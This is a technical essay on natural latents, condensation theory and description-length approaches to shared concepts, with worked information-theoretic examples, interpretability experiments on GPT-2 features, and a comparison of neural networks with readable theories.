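A gas at equilibrium comes closer to the ideal. If two separate chunks of gas in the same container each have an enormous number of molecules, measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. The molecules also move chaotically, so once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

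Bob might instead model every molecule between the two chunks. His variables mediate between the chunks, so they must approximately determine the temperature, even if temperature is not one of them. Temperature also determines other redundant variables, such as whether the gas is above 50 °C.

Whether the chunks are independent given the temperature depends partly on what the agents can calculate. If one side of the container was once colder and the molecules follow deterministic laws, an observer with unlimited computing power could find further correlations between the chunks, so temperature would no longer mediate between them for that observer.

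### Looking for the bias inside a network

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the theorem to interpretability. Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers equally well with a large neural network. A researcher examines the network's activations to see how they relate to the first 100 numbers and the next 100:

| What the researcher finds | What Alice can conclude |
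|---|---|
| Some activations mediate between the two sets of numbers | They encode the die's bias, and perhaps other things |
| Some activations can be estimated from either set alone | The bias determines them |
| The same activations do both | They are approximately isomorphic to the bias |

These tests connect something inside the network to something in Alice's model without anyone first having to guess a name for it. The researcher still has to find the right activations, and in the first case the bias may be mixed with so much else that it is hard to extract.

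### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two parts are independent given that shared value. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows how fragile this condition is by comparing three measures from information theory. Gács and Körner's measure (1973) is the most information that a variable can contain if each part alone determines it. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one part saves in describing the other. Wyner's measure (1975) is the least information that an exact mediator can carry.

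The table applies all three to a fair coin flip and a copy of the result that is sometimes wrong:

| How often the copy is wrong | Recoverable from either part | Mutual information | Needed to mediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

An exact natural latent requires the second and fourth columns to be equal. Even one error in every 200 copies rules it out, although this removes less than 5% of the mutual information. An approximate natural latent still exists at this noise level, because the original flip mediates exactly and the copy leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. When the copy is wrong 10% of the time, it leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the one-bit flip, so the two are hardly redundant.

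For two Gaussian measurements, such as readings from two thermometers in one room, the errors have a lower limit. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* measures redundancy error as the information the second reading adds about the variable once the first is known. If the readings have correlation ρ, any exact mediator has an average redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits, which is 0.46 bits for a correlation of 0.9. This limit approaches half a bit as the thermometers improve, and drops to zero only when their readings are identical. If some mediation error is allowed, both kinds of error can be as low as 0.18 bits at the same correlation, where the readings share 1.2 bits. These errors matter much less when the readings share a great deal of information.

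This weaker measure of redundancy also allows partly random variables, such as an estimate with a little noise added. A fixed function of the data would be easier to inspect. Wentworth and Lorell announced in 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that whenever a partly random approximate natural latent exists, so does one that is a fixed function of the data, but other researchers found a mistake in the proof. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, proved the result with the help of language models and checked it by computer.

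The new proof shows that, for two observables with finitely many values, the fixed function's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the random variable. Work posted in the comments lowered the factor to 96, and Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true value is around 2. Even 96 is too large for many uses. For example, the total error for the coin's bias is about one bit, so a similar bound would be about 96 bits, far more than the roughly 3.9 bits the two batches share.

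### Two shortest programs in a bar

Natural latents can also be defined in terms of shortest programs. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(y | x) the length of the shortest program that turns x into y.

Suppose a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, ideal reasoners who consider every program that could have produced their observations and give shorter programs more weight. The customer points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a picture of the same drink to check, then brings another glass of it. If the bartender had sorted drinks by strength and the customer by colour, the customer could have asked for a blue drink and received a pink one. How do they settle on the same category after so few examples?

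Ordinary description-length theory can't answer this, because it compares programs only by their length and output, regardless of whether any part of a program corresponds to a kind of drink.

The algorithmic version therefore puts conditions on how the program is organised. Each drink xᵢ is the output of a program that receives a shared string Λ and a separate string φᵢ with the details of that drink. In this setting, the two conditions are:

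- **Mediation:** Λ and all the separate strings together are approximately the shortest description of all the drinks. Anything relevant to more than one drink must then be in Λ.
- **Redundancy:** for each drink, Λ and that drink's separate string are approximately the shortest description of it alone. Λ can then contain only what is present in every drink.

Either condition is easy to meet by itself. Λ could contain a complete description of every drink, or it could be empty. But if Λ meets the first condition to within ε bits, and Λ′ meets the second to within ε′ bits, then

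K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where x is all the drinks together. In words, a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, a short program can translate either string into the other. The customer can then expect the new drink to be an ordinary member of the category.

With several kinds of drink, the two inductors must also agree on how to group them. Suppose drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one natural latent, drinks 3 and 4 share another, and drinks 6 and 8 share a third. If the three groups have no other information in common, there is only one way to divide the drinks, and both inductors can find it. Real drinks also have glasses, liquids and prices in common, so the inductors must first set aside the background knowledge they share. The argument assumes that such latent strings can be found, and does not prove that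 they exist for real drinks.

### Concepts that an agent can revise

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) also uses program length, but to describe concepts whose boundaries change. Greek astronomers, for example, once had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, which turned out to be the same planet.

Hu represents an agent's experience as a string I and divides it into two concepts, P₁ and P₂. Anyone who has two of the three strings must be able to recover the third using almost no extra information. The quality of the division depends on its excess information:

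Δ = K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I)

If the whole experience takes 1,000 bits to describe and the two concepts take 600 and 450, the excess is 50 bits. The excess is large when the concepts repeat each other or contain material that was not in the experience. New experience goes to whichever concept gives the smaller total.

To share a concept, one agent sends a small seed, such as a few examples of avocados. The other agent reconstructs the rest by applying the same procedure to its own experience. A smaller seed takes fewer bits to send but more computation to expand.

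This account is more flexible than natural latents, but minimising the excess doesn't guarantee that two agents will choose the same concepts. Hu proves an upper bound on the number of divisions with an excess of up to L bits, and this bound grows roughly as 2^L. The length of the shortest program is also uncomputable in general, so in practice an agent could compare only upper bounds on it.

Hu also proves that two objects can share information without any string containing it. Suppose A, C and Z are independent random numbers, each n bits long, and let B be Z × A and D be Z + C, both modulo a prime number. The pairs (A, C) and (B, D) each take about 2n bits to describe, but together they take only 3n, so they share about n bits. Yet when n is large, no string that can be computed from each pair separately is enough to recover B from D.

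### What Alice and Bob must already agree on

The theorem requires both agents to divide the data into the same parts, and a different division can give a different natural latent or none. Suppose three bakeries each deliver thousands of doughnuts. The proportion of large doughnuts is unknown but the same at all three. The proportion of chocolate doughnuts is also unknown, and it is the same at the first two bakeries but unrelated at the third. A mediator between the three deliveries must include the chocolate proportion that the first two share, but that proportion can't be estimated from the third delivery, so there is no natural latent over all three. If Alice and Bob record only the sizes, the proportion of large doughnuts is a natural latent. If they record everything but leave out the third bakery, the two proportions together form a natural latent.

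Everyday categories often pose the same difficulty. A variable that made individual people independent of one another would have to include what children have in common, what Welsh speakers have in common, and so on. Nobody could recover all of that from one person, but average height can be recovered from any large sample. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that everyday concepts are more complicated structures built from several natural latents. Condensation allows different latent variables for different groups of parts and has a more general agreement theorem.

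One reply is that space and time provide a natural division, because every sensor has a location and takes readings at particular moments. This probably helps with physical measurements, but it is less clear how it would help two agents divide up a legal argument or a poem.

Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions, and small differences can matter a lot. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a communication channel carrying a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that the channel is broken and its output is unrelated to the input, but gives probability 2^−50 to the output being a perfect copy. Bob is almost sure that the output is a perfect copy, but gives probability 2^−50 to the channel being broken.

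About 50 bits of evidence would turn either agent's beliefs into the other's, which is very little compared with a million bits of data. Yet for Alice an empty variable is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit, while for Bob the entire million-bit message is a natural latent with a similar error.

The guarantee in *Natural Latents* does not cover models that agree only approximately on the data, as a reply to a reader in the online discussion accepts. Some readers of the counterexample thought this was reasonable, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can also change how scientists divide up a whole subject. Even so, finding that two models' predictions match to within a few bits is not enough to show that they share natural latents.

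### Translating a variable without naming it

Isomorphic variables carry the same information but can represent it differently. Suppose pupils take 200 tests of numerical skill and 200 of verbal skill, and the data is split into two parts, each containing half the tests of each kind. Either part gives a good estimate of both skills, so the pair of skills is approximately a natural latent. General ability and the difference between the skills form another, isomorphic pair. The theorem guarantees that people can translate between the two pairs, but it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

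Dividing the data differently can settle which latent variable to prefer, which the score could not do. If the two parts are halves of the number tests only, the natural latent is skill with numbers, not general ability. But to divide the data this way, someone has to know which tests are about numbers before any variable has a name.

A translation can also be short to write down but impractical to use. A few lines of code can factor a product of two primes by trying every possible divisor. The product and its pair of factors therefore determine each other, and K(factors | product) is tiny. But if the product has 600 digits, the program would run for far longer than the age of the universe, and neither conditional entropy nor program length includes running time.

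Even a quick translation may not lead to a word that people know, because there may be no name for a variable that every good model has to represent. People's categories also depend partly on what matters to them. A bartender has good reason to separate alcoholic drinks from non-alcoholic ones, even if another division would compress the data better.

### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell see signs that different minds settle on many of the same concepts. Young children can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already picked out the thing it refers to. Researchers find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and they can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works. In their 2024 Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging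 on a shared statistical model of reality.

Another explanation is that the networks have learned from much the same human record. People choose what to photograph and how to frame it, using cameras designed for human eyes. They write about the same objects, in categories that suit their needs. A vision model and a language model might represent cars similarly because both learned from data shaped by how people use cars.

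The evidence that different networks learn the same features is stronger for simple features than for complex ones. Many vision networks learn to detect edges, which are an efficient way to describe almost any photograph, but there is less evidence that they represent dogs or trees in equally similar ways. Researchers may also be more likely to notice features that match across networks than features that don't.

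The theorem is compatible with both explanations, since it applies only to agents that already make the same predictions about the same data. If that data came from people, the shared variables could reflect human choices as well as the structure of the world. Even temperature depends on a choice of scale, because a chunk of five molecules would not give a reliable estimate of it. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to compare networks whose data have much less in common, such as one trained on text and one trained only on protein simulations.

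Convergence of whole representations also would not guarantee that individual variables match. Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders on activations from the same language model, Llama 3 8B, using the same data, and the two shared only 30% of their features.

Present evidence suggests that shared human data is enough to explain most of the convergence researchers have observed. This convergence still helps people translate between a network's concepts and their own, but it gives much less assurance that a future system would share human concepts if it learned mainly from its own experiments or simulations.

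## Scoring latent variables by how easily questions can be answered

A natural latent is a single variable covering every part of the data. The three bakeries had none, because two of them shared a proportion of chocolate doughnuts and the third did not. Condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat proposed in 2025, handles such cases by allowing many latent variables, each with a list of the parts it helps to explain. It also considers the description length needed to recover every subset of the data, instead of only the total needed to recover all of it.

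A weather record shows how these can conflict. In *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), Demski supposes that half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy. Each day can then have its own codeword of one or two bits without any waste. If the three kinds of day are instead equally common, each day takes 1.58 bits, which isn't a whole number, so the best codes pack several days together. Five days have 243 possible combinations, which fit into 8 bits, but no bit belongs to a single day, so someone has to decode the whole block to find out whether it rained on Wednesday.

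### Notebooks at an information desk

In an earlier essay, *Condensation* (2025), Demski explains the theory with an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a known list. They look up the answers in notebooks, and each notebook has tags showing which questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks any number of questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. Demski scores the notebooks only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, ignoring shelf space and the clerk's thinking.

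Suppose questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations. If each subject's notebook explains them, the clerk must carry two copies of the explanation for a visitor who asks about both subjects. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this. If it were also tagged with French history, the clerk would fetch it for visitors who don't need it. The most efficient arrangement files each piece of information under exactly the questions that require it.

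### The simple score and the conditioned score

In the formal theory, the questions are random variables X₁, …, X_n, called the given variables. They are often observations, but they can be any variables people already use. For each set S of given variables, the model may have one latent variable Y_S, which contributes to exactly the variables in S. Most of these latent variables are usually empty. The ones that contribute to a given variable must together determine it exactly, so its noise is held in a latent variable that contributes only to it.

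To answer a set of questions A, the clerk needs every Y_S for which S overlaps A. The simple score adds up their entropies, which are their average lengths in bits:

simple(A) = Σ H(Y_S), over every S that overlaps A

This can overstate the cost. Whenever the clerk fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics, the one on differential equations comes too, so the first can rely on the second and be shorter. The conditioned score allows for this by counting only what each latent variable adds to those above it, meaning those that contribute to everything in S and to something else as well:

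conditioned(A) = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T with T ⊋ S), over every S that overlaps A

Neither score can be lower than H(X_A), the joint entropy of the given variables in A. As Harwood explains in *Condensation: Motivation and Definitions* (2026), no code can send their values in fewer bits on average. The latent variables the clerk fetches determine X_A, so they must contain at least this much information.

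Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works through a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words then each come at random from two possibilities, "cat" and "dog" for animals or "hammer" and "saw" for tools. The topic is one bit, and each word adds one more. The table gives the conditioned score, in bits, for three ways of filing this information:

| Filing | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
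|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lower bound, H(X_A) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In the third row, the file for word 1 needs its own copy of the topic, so the topic is counted twice for any question that covers word 1 and another word. The misfiling can be detected from the questions where this double counting occurs.

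The two scores differ if the topic is under all three words and each word's own file contains the whole word. Finding word 1 then has a simple score of 3 bits, one for the topic and two for the word. Its conditioned score is 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the word, because someone who knows the topic needs only one more bit to find the word.

### Thirty-six points in four clusters

A larger example shows what total description length does not measure. Suppose 36 points on a map form four clusters of nine, and the clusters form two groups of two. Each group lies in one of 256 districts, which takes 8 bits to state. Each cluster lies in one of 16 blocks within its group's district, and each point lies in one of 16 cells within its cluster's block. Stating a block or a cell takes 4 bits. The whole map therefore has 2 × 8 + 4 × 4 + 36 × 4 = 176 bits of information.

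One model of the map predicts each point from all the earlier ones, as language models do with words. Its latent variables are the new information in each point, and the information in the first point contributes to all 36 points. Another model might use a neural network to turn one long random code into the whole map, so its only latent variable, the code, contributes to every point. A hierarchical model has a latent variable for each group's district, each cluster's block and each point's cell.

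| Model | Last point | Last cluster | All 36 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each point separately | 16 | 144 | 576 |
| Each point from the earlier ones | 176 | 176 | 176 |
| One code for the whole map | 176 | 176 | 176 |
| Groups, clusters and points | 16 | 48 | 176 |
| Lower bound | 16 | 48 | 176 |

The last three models give every map the same probability and describe the whole map in 176 bits, so their total description lengths differ only by the number of bits needed to state each model. But finding the last point takes 176 bits in two of the models and 16 bits in the hierarchical one.

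The hierarchical model reaches the lower bound because any point reveals its own district and block. If the clusters were blurred clouds, one point would give only an estimate of its cluster's centre, and the score would be somewhat above the bound for small questions. If all the clouds also shared one of three possible shapes, answering any question would require fetching up to 1.58 bits to specify the shape, because a single point reveals very little about it.

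The conditioned score can also distinguish models that differ only by a rotation. Suppose that pupils take ten large batches of number tests and ten of word tests, and that each batch measures a skill to about 5 bits of precision. To recover one batch of number tests, the clerk needs 5 bits for skill with numbers, plus the noise in that batch. In the rotated model, general ability and the difference between the skills both contribute to every batch, so recovering the same batch takes 10 bits plus the noise. The two models have the same evidence and need the same number of bits to recover all the scores.

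As with natural latents, this preference depends on how somebody divided the data. If every batch contained tests of both kinds, the two versions would tie on every question. The choice of given variables therefore helps determine which version is preferred, as the description language did in earlier examples.

### Perfect condensation

A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals H(X_A) for every set of questions A. Theorem 5.10 of Eisenstat's paper says that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

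- Any one of the given variables that a latent variable contributes to is enough to determine it.
- Once the latent variables above it are known, a latent variable is independent of all the others except those below it.

The reason is clearer from an identity for the excess in the conditioned score:

conditioned(A) − H(X_A) = D(A) + H(Y fetched for A | X_A)

The first term, D(A), measures the dependence among the fetched latent variables that the hierarchy does not account for. The second is the information the clerk fetches that nobody could work out from the answers, such as the exact centre of a cluster when the question concerns one point. Neither term can be negative, so the excess is zero only when both are zero.

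### What two good condensations must share

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same given variables. According to Theorem 5.15, their condensations must agree in the sense that, for every set S, Alice's Y_S together with everything above it determines Bob's corresponding collection, and vice versa.

The individual latent variables can still differ. In the example with three words, Alice's file for word 2 might contain "dog", while Bob's records only that it is the second word of its pair. Bob's file alone does not determine Alice's, because the second word could also be "saw". Once both add the topic, each can work out the other's file.

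The argument for agreement resembles the one for natural latents. Alice's topic is a function of word 1, and Bob's files with word 1 among their tags determine word 1. They therefore determine the topic, and so do his files for word 2. Since these two collections are independent given the files they have in common, the common files must determine the topic by themselves. Repeating the step with word 3 leaves only Bob's files that have all three tags. In general, if U and V are two collections of latent variables and Z is something that both nearly determine, then

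H(Z | U ∩ V) ≤ H(Z | U) + H(Z | V) + I(U; V | U ∩ V)

Each step can add to the error. Theorem 6.8 covers imperfect condensations by adding up these errors, and it allows some choice about where to stop. Stopping before the last step would give a smaller error but show only that Bob's files covering both word 1 and word 2, whether or not they also cover word 3, determine the topic. This weaker conclusion is useful when some of the information has leaked into neighbouring latent variables, because a slightly larger collection of them can still recover it.

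Demski notes that, in Eisenstat's view, agents with similar observations can share concepts without there being one correct way to represent the world. The theorem is stronger than this view suggests, since the given variables determine a perfect condensation, when one exists, up to this kind of translation.

### Converting to and from natural latents

Any natural latent gives a condensation. Put the natural latent Λ at the top, contributing to every given variable, store each given variable in its own file, and leave the other files empty. If the mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε, the conditioned score satisfies

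H(Λ) + Σ_{i∈A} H(X_i | Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + H(X_A | Λ) + ε = H(X_A) + H(Λ | X_A) + ε ≤ H(X_A) + 2ε

The first step uses mediation and the last uses redundancy. Suppose the variables are a coin flip and a copy of it that is wrong 0.5% of the time, and Λ is the flip. Recovering the copy then takes 1.045 bits, while the lower bound is 1 bit. The agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of the one for perfect condensations.

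The conversion is less complete in the other direction. Starting from a condensation, one can take any group of given variables and collect all the latent variables that contribute to more than one of them. This collection approximately mediates between the variables in the group. It may not be recoverable from each variable alone, but it is recoverable from the rest of the group when any one variable is left out, which makes it a weak natural latent.

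In the bakery example, a condensation would assign the proportion of large doughnuts to all three deliveries and the proportion of chocolate ones to the first two. The two proportions together form only a weak natural latent, because both can be estimated from any two deliveries but not from the third alone. A group has an ordinary natural latent when nearly everything its members share is common to all of them.

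### Cases without a good condensation

Perfect condensation is often impossible, even approximately. Demski traces this to negative interaction information, where two variables become more dependent once a third is known. For example, two people each flip a fair coin, and a third given variable records whether the results match. Any two of these variables determine the third, but any two are also independent, so a latent variable that two of them each determined would have to be constant. Filing the three variables separately takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2 bits of information. Putting both flips in a shared file reduces the total to 2 bits, but then answering a one-bit question also takes 2 bits.

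Another difficulty arises when each given variable carries little information about a latent variable. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each given variable is a single flip. Demski offers the bias as the obvious top latent variable for such flips, but if the file for the bias takes 4.4 bits, recovering one flip takes about 5.1 bits instead of 1. The bias works much better when each given variable is a batch of 1,000 flips. A batch contains about 726 bits, so a small remaining uncertainty about the bias hardly matters.

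An algorithmic version of the theory replaces latent variables with strings of bits and entropy with string length. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives an example with two red squares on a black background. A program draws the picture using one string that combines the parts of the picture, another for "red square", and one for each particular square. Drawing a whole square requires three strings, whose total length is close to the minimum, but drawing a single red pixel requires the same three, which is much longer than necessary.

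This version fails on a random sequence in which 70% of the digits are 1. Each digit carries 0.88 bits of information, but a separate string for it must be at least one bit long. Adding a string that records the 70% therefore does not shorten the encoding unless the digits are grouped, and grouping makes single digits harder to look up. Demski suggests allowing symbols to have fractional lengths, so that a symbol with a probability of 70% counts as 0.51 bits. He says he is unsure how best to work this out in full.

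The retrieval rule is also artificial. Demski observes that the results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag. If the top notebook could instead contain instructions for choosing the rest, the best arrangement would trivially be to store a separately compressed answer to every possible request. Penalizing storage would discourage this. A theory that penalized both storage and retrieval might favour shared notebooks, but nobody has developed one.

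Like the theory of natural latents, condensation ignores running time, so a short notebook may take a clerk centuries to decode. A condensation also doesn't name its latent variables, but it does give each one a scope, the list of given variables to which it contributes. If a latent variable contributes to every batch of number tests and to no others, a reader has a good idea of what to look for. But people still have to find a description that predicts the latent variable's values, and the scope helps only if they already understand the given variables.

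### Looser conditions

In 2026 Eisenstat outlined research on a looser standard, almost perfect condensation. It requires only that a latent variable be nearly determined by a sufficiently large number of the given variables it contributes to. This suits a coin's bias, which takes many flips to estimate well. The standard also limits the number of latent variables and requires the independence conditions to hold approximately.

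The strength of the agreement then depends on how much the scopes differ. If every two latent variables in each condensation contribute to sufficiently different sets of given variables, Alice's latent variables should match Bob's one to one. If this is true only of Alice's, Bob's should fall into groups that match hers. Even without this condition, a small set of Bob's should determine each of Alice's. Eisenstat thinks these theorems can be proved, but has not published a full treatment. His worked example uses dice with unknown biases, where each given variable is the sum of two rolls, and he would like less artificial examples.

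Pictures may be one of the harder cases. A latent variable for a tree's position affects many points in a picture, and one for the shape of a branch affects fewer. If the branch is much smaller than the tree, the points outside the branch are enough to locate the tree. When the sizes are closer, the two variables are harder to separate. A random walk has a similar problem. One person might describe it by its position halfway through, then at the quarter points, and so on, while another chooses slightly different times. Their latent variables do not match one to one, but a few of one person's positions nearly determine each of the other's.

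Later work has shown that if the conditioned score is close to its lower bound for the relevant questions, then this standard's reconstruction and independence conditions hold with errors no larger than the score's excess over that bound. The reverse is not always true, because the score also covers very small questions. For example, a model that stores a coin's bias can meet the standard almost perfectly and still score badly on a question about one flip.

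### A test on GPT-2

Kirchner calculated the score for features of trained language models, which he believes nobody had done before. He ran 50,000 short passages through each model and took its activations at the last token. He broke these down with a sparse autoencoder, with principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation), and with random directions as a control. He turned each feature into an on-or-off variable and defined its scope as the token positions it correlated with. He then measured how many bits the most informative features saved compared with storing every token separately.

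The first data set was artificial, with eight tokens and seven hidden on-or-off variables, each on 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder's features achieved 86% of the best possible saving, and did best when the threshold made each feature active 15% of the time. On the openings of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder again did better than principal components, which did better than random directions, though by smaller margins. This was true for both a small four-layer network and the smallest version of GPT-2. The sparse autoencoder's best feature was active on "once upon a time there was a", which gives information about all eight tokens. On random passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits.

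Principal components scored best on a task in which GPT-2 was given five random words, then the first word again, and had to continue with the second. The positions shared the identity of the first word, which was one of 50. Each of the sparse autoencoder's four best features was active on a single word, such as "gym", so together they carried about 0.56 bits about which word it was. The principal components each covered about 20% of the words, and four such features can carry up to 2.9 bits. Which method scores best therefore depends on whether the shared information is a set of rare on-or-off properties or a choice among many values.

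These rankings depend on several choices that the theory does not determine, including how to assign scopes. Kirchner uses correlation because condensation concerns the information a latent variable carries about the data, but he admits that his main reason was that it worked on the small example. One alternative is to delete a feature and see which of the model's predictions get worse. In the three-word example, deleting the topic affects the predictions for words 2 and 3 but not for word 1, which the model predicts before the topic is available. Assigning scopes this way would reproduce the misfiled version in the first table.

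His experiment did not test the agreement theorem. To test it, he suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starts and checking whether their best features, with their scopes, determine each other as it predicts. Paulo and Belrose found that many individual features learned by one autoencoder in such a pair do not appear in the other. But the theorem applies only when both condensations score well, and even then it implies only that collections of latent variables determine each other. Nobody appears to have measured whether pairs with better scores agree more.

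## Selection among opaque hypotheses

Someone who only wants good predictions can treat each hypothesis as an opaque program and compare programs by their length and the probability they gave to the data, without interpreting their internal parts. Nobody has to choose the variables that the questions are about, as condensation requires, and two agents don't have to divide the data in the same way, as natural latents require. This approach has a theoretical guarantee that a restricted language of readable theories can't offer. Its practical counterpart, training large neural networks to predict text, has produced the strongest AI models.

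### Predicting with every program at once

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that uses every possible computer program. The programs are bit strings that form a prefix code, and each one outputs a sequence of bits. Solomonoff induction gives an observed sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^−L(p), over every program p whose output begins with x

where L(p) is the program's length. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Programs that have made a wrong prediction drop out of the sum, and the shorter survivors count for more.

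Noisy data fit into the same scheme. If a program of L bits can calculate the true probability P(x) of every sequence, the sum contains a contribution of at least 2^−L P(x), apart from a constant factor that depends on the programming language. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + L

Solomonoff's predictor therefore needs at most L more bits to encode the data than a predictor that knew the true process from the start, however much data there is. This is the same kind of penalty as the one for learning a coin's bias, but the hypotheses are all programs instead of all biases.

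The bound also limits the errors in the predicted probabilities. If M_t and P_t are the probabilities that the predictor and the true process assign to a 1 at step t, the expected sum of (M_t − P_t)² over all time is at most (L ln 2)/2. For a true program of L = 1,000 bits, this limit is about 347. The expected number of steps at which the two probabilities differ by 0.1 or more is then at most about 34,700, even if the data never end. If the sequence has no randomness, the predictor can assign the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, because each such step adds at least one bit to a total log loss that cannot exceed 1,000 bits.

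This argument doesn't refer to a program's parts, so it works equally well for a neat equation and for machine code that no programmer could follow. Changing the programming language increases L by at most a constant equal to the length of an interpreter for the old language. But nobody can compute the predictor exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has gone a long time without output will ever output another bit.

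### Same predictions, different variables

Suppose two programs predict the same telescope readings, but one represents a planet's position relative to the Sun and the other represents it relative to the Earth. If the second program is 40 bits longer, it starts with about a trillionth of the first one's weight. Observations don't change this ratio, because both programs make the same predictions. In a different programming language, the second program might be shorter.

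Two people who use Solomonoff induction with different languages will therefore eventually make nearly the same predictions, but their highest-weighted programs may have no corresponding parts. The bound doesn't require the true program to have the most weight, because any number of programs that make the same predictions can share the weight. If the predictor switched between two such programs, a goal defined by a latent variable could lose its meaning, as in an ontological crisis, even if the predictions stayed the same.

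### Next-token loss as a code length

Large neural networks are the practical version of this approach. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, as training a compressor on a very large text collection. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log P(next token), so multiplying the loss by the number of tokens gives the length of a code for the text, provided the receiver already has the network.

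OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity on held-out text from its own codebase. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token. A million tokens of code would then take about 1.43 million bits to encode with GPT-3.5 and 1.10 million with the later model.

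These figures leave out the bits needed to send the network to the receiver. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16 trillion bits. At 1.1 bits per token, ten trillion tokens of text take 11 trillion bits, so the weights would make up more than half of the message.

Prequential coding avoids sending them. The sender and receiver begin with the same training program and the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first block of text using that network's poor predictions. Both then train their copies on the block, which gives them identical networks again, and use these for the second block. The total length is

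L(training program) + Σ_t −log₂ P(x_t | network trained on everything before x_t)

The receiver rebuilds every network from the text it has already decoded. As with the coin of unknown bias, the early predictions take extra bits because the network is still learning. The number of weights affects the code length only by changing how quickly the network learns.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares ways to encode the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits. Sending the labels without a model takes about 199,000 bits. Prequential coding took about 4,000 bits, and a standard method for encoding the weights took several times as many. A network with far more weights than there are images can therefore still give a very short description of their labels.

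### When a network overtakes a readable theory

Suppose a readable theory takes 1,000 bits to state. A network takes 1,000,000 bits but predicts better, saving 0.01 bits per observation. The network gives the shorter total description after

(1,000,000 − 1,000) / 0.01 = 99.9 million observations

After 200 million observations, the network is ahead by about a million bits. A designer who values readability could add a penalty to the network's length, but each bit of penalty delays its selection by only 100 observations. A penalty of ten million bits would delay it only until about 1.1 billion observations.

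Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior could permanently favor the readable theory because it limits how much the data can count. With α below 99.9 million, the bits the network saves in encoding the data could never offset the bits needed to describe its weights. But a designer who sets α this low has decided in advance to tolerate slightly worse predictions.

Prequential coding replaces the million bits for the weights with the cost of learning. Suppose the training program takes 10,000 bits. For the first 1,000 observations, the network needs one bit more per observation than it will when fully trained, and this excess then shrinks. The result depends on how fast:

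| Excess after t observations, in bits | Network predicts better after | Network has the shorter total code after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000/t | 100,000 | 1.75 million |
| (1,000/t)^0.5 | 10 million | 42 million |
| (1,000/t)^0.3 | 4.6 billion | 15 billion |

The first row describes learning in a model with a fixed number of well-behaved parameters. It breaks even almost 60 times earlier than sending the weights does. The last row breaks even 150 times later than sending the weights does, so a sender who already had the trained network would do better to send its weights. The last row is the closest to real language models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted an exponent of 0.28 to the fall in loss with more training text. But developers train on trillions of tokens, so even 15 billion observations would be a small fraction of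 their data.

These calculations all assume that the network's advantage lasts. If the readable theory is true, as in the simulations by Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues, the network can't save any more bits in encoding the data, so it never catches up. But for ordinary text, no known readable theory predicts nearly as well as a large network.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a similar trade-off inside a single network, where training can settle in different regions of the space of possible weights. Watanabe's penalty of λ log₂ n applies to each region separately, with a smaller λ for simpler solutions. If a simple solution has a λ of 50 and a complex one has a λ of 500 but saves 0.01 bits per observation, the simple one has the shorter code until about 890,000 observations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that the complex solution may be the one the developers intended,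 so a network could settle on the wrong solution for a while even if the data specify the right one perfectly. However, the formula describes a Bayesian posterior, and ordinary training may not follow it.

### The fall in loss during 2026

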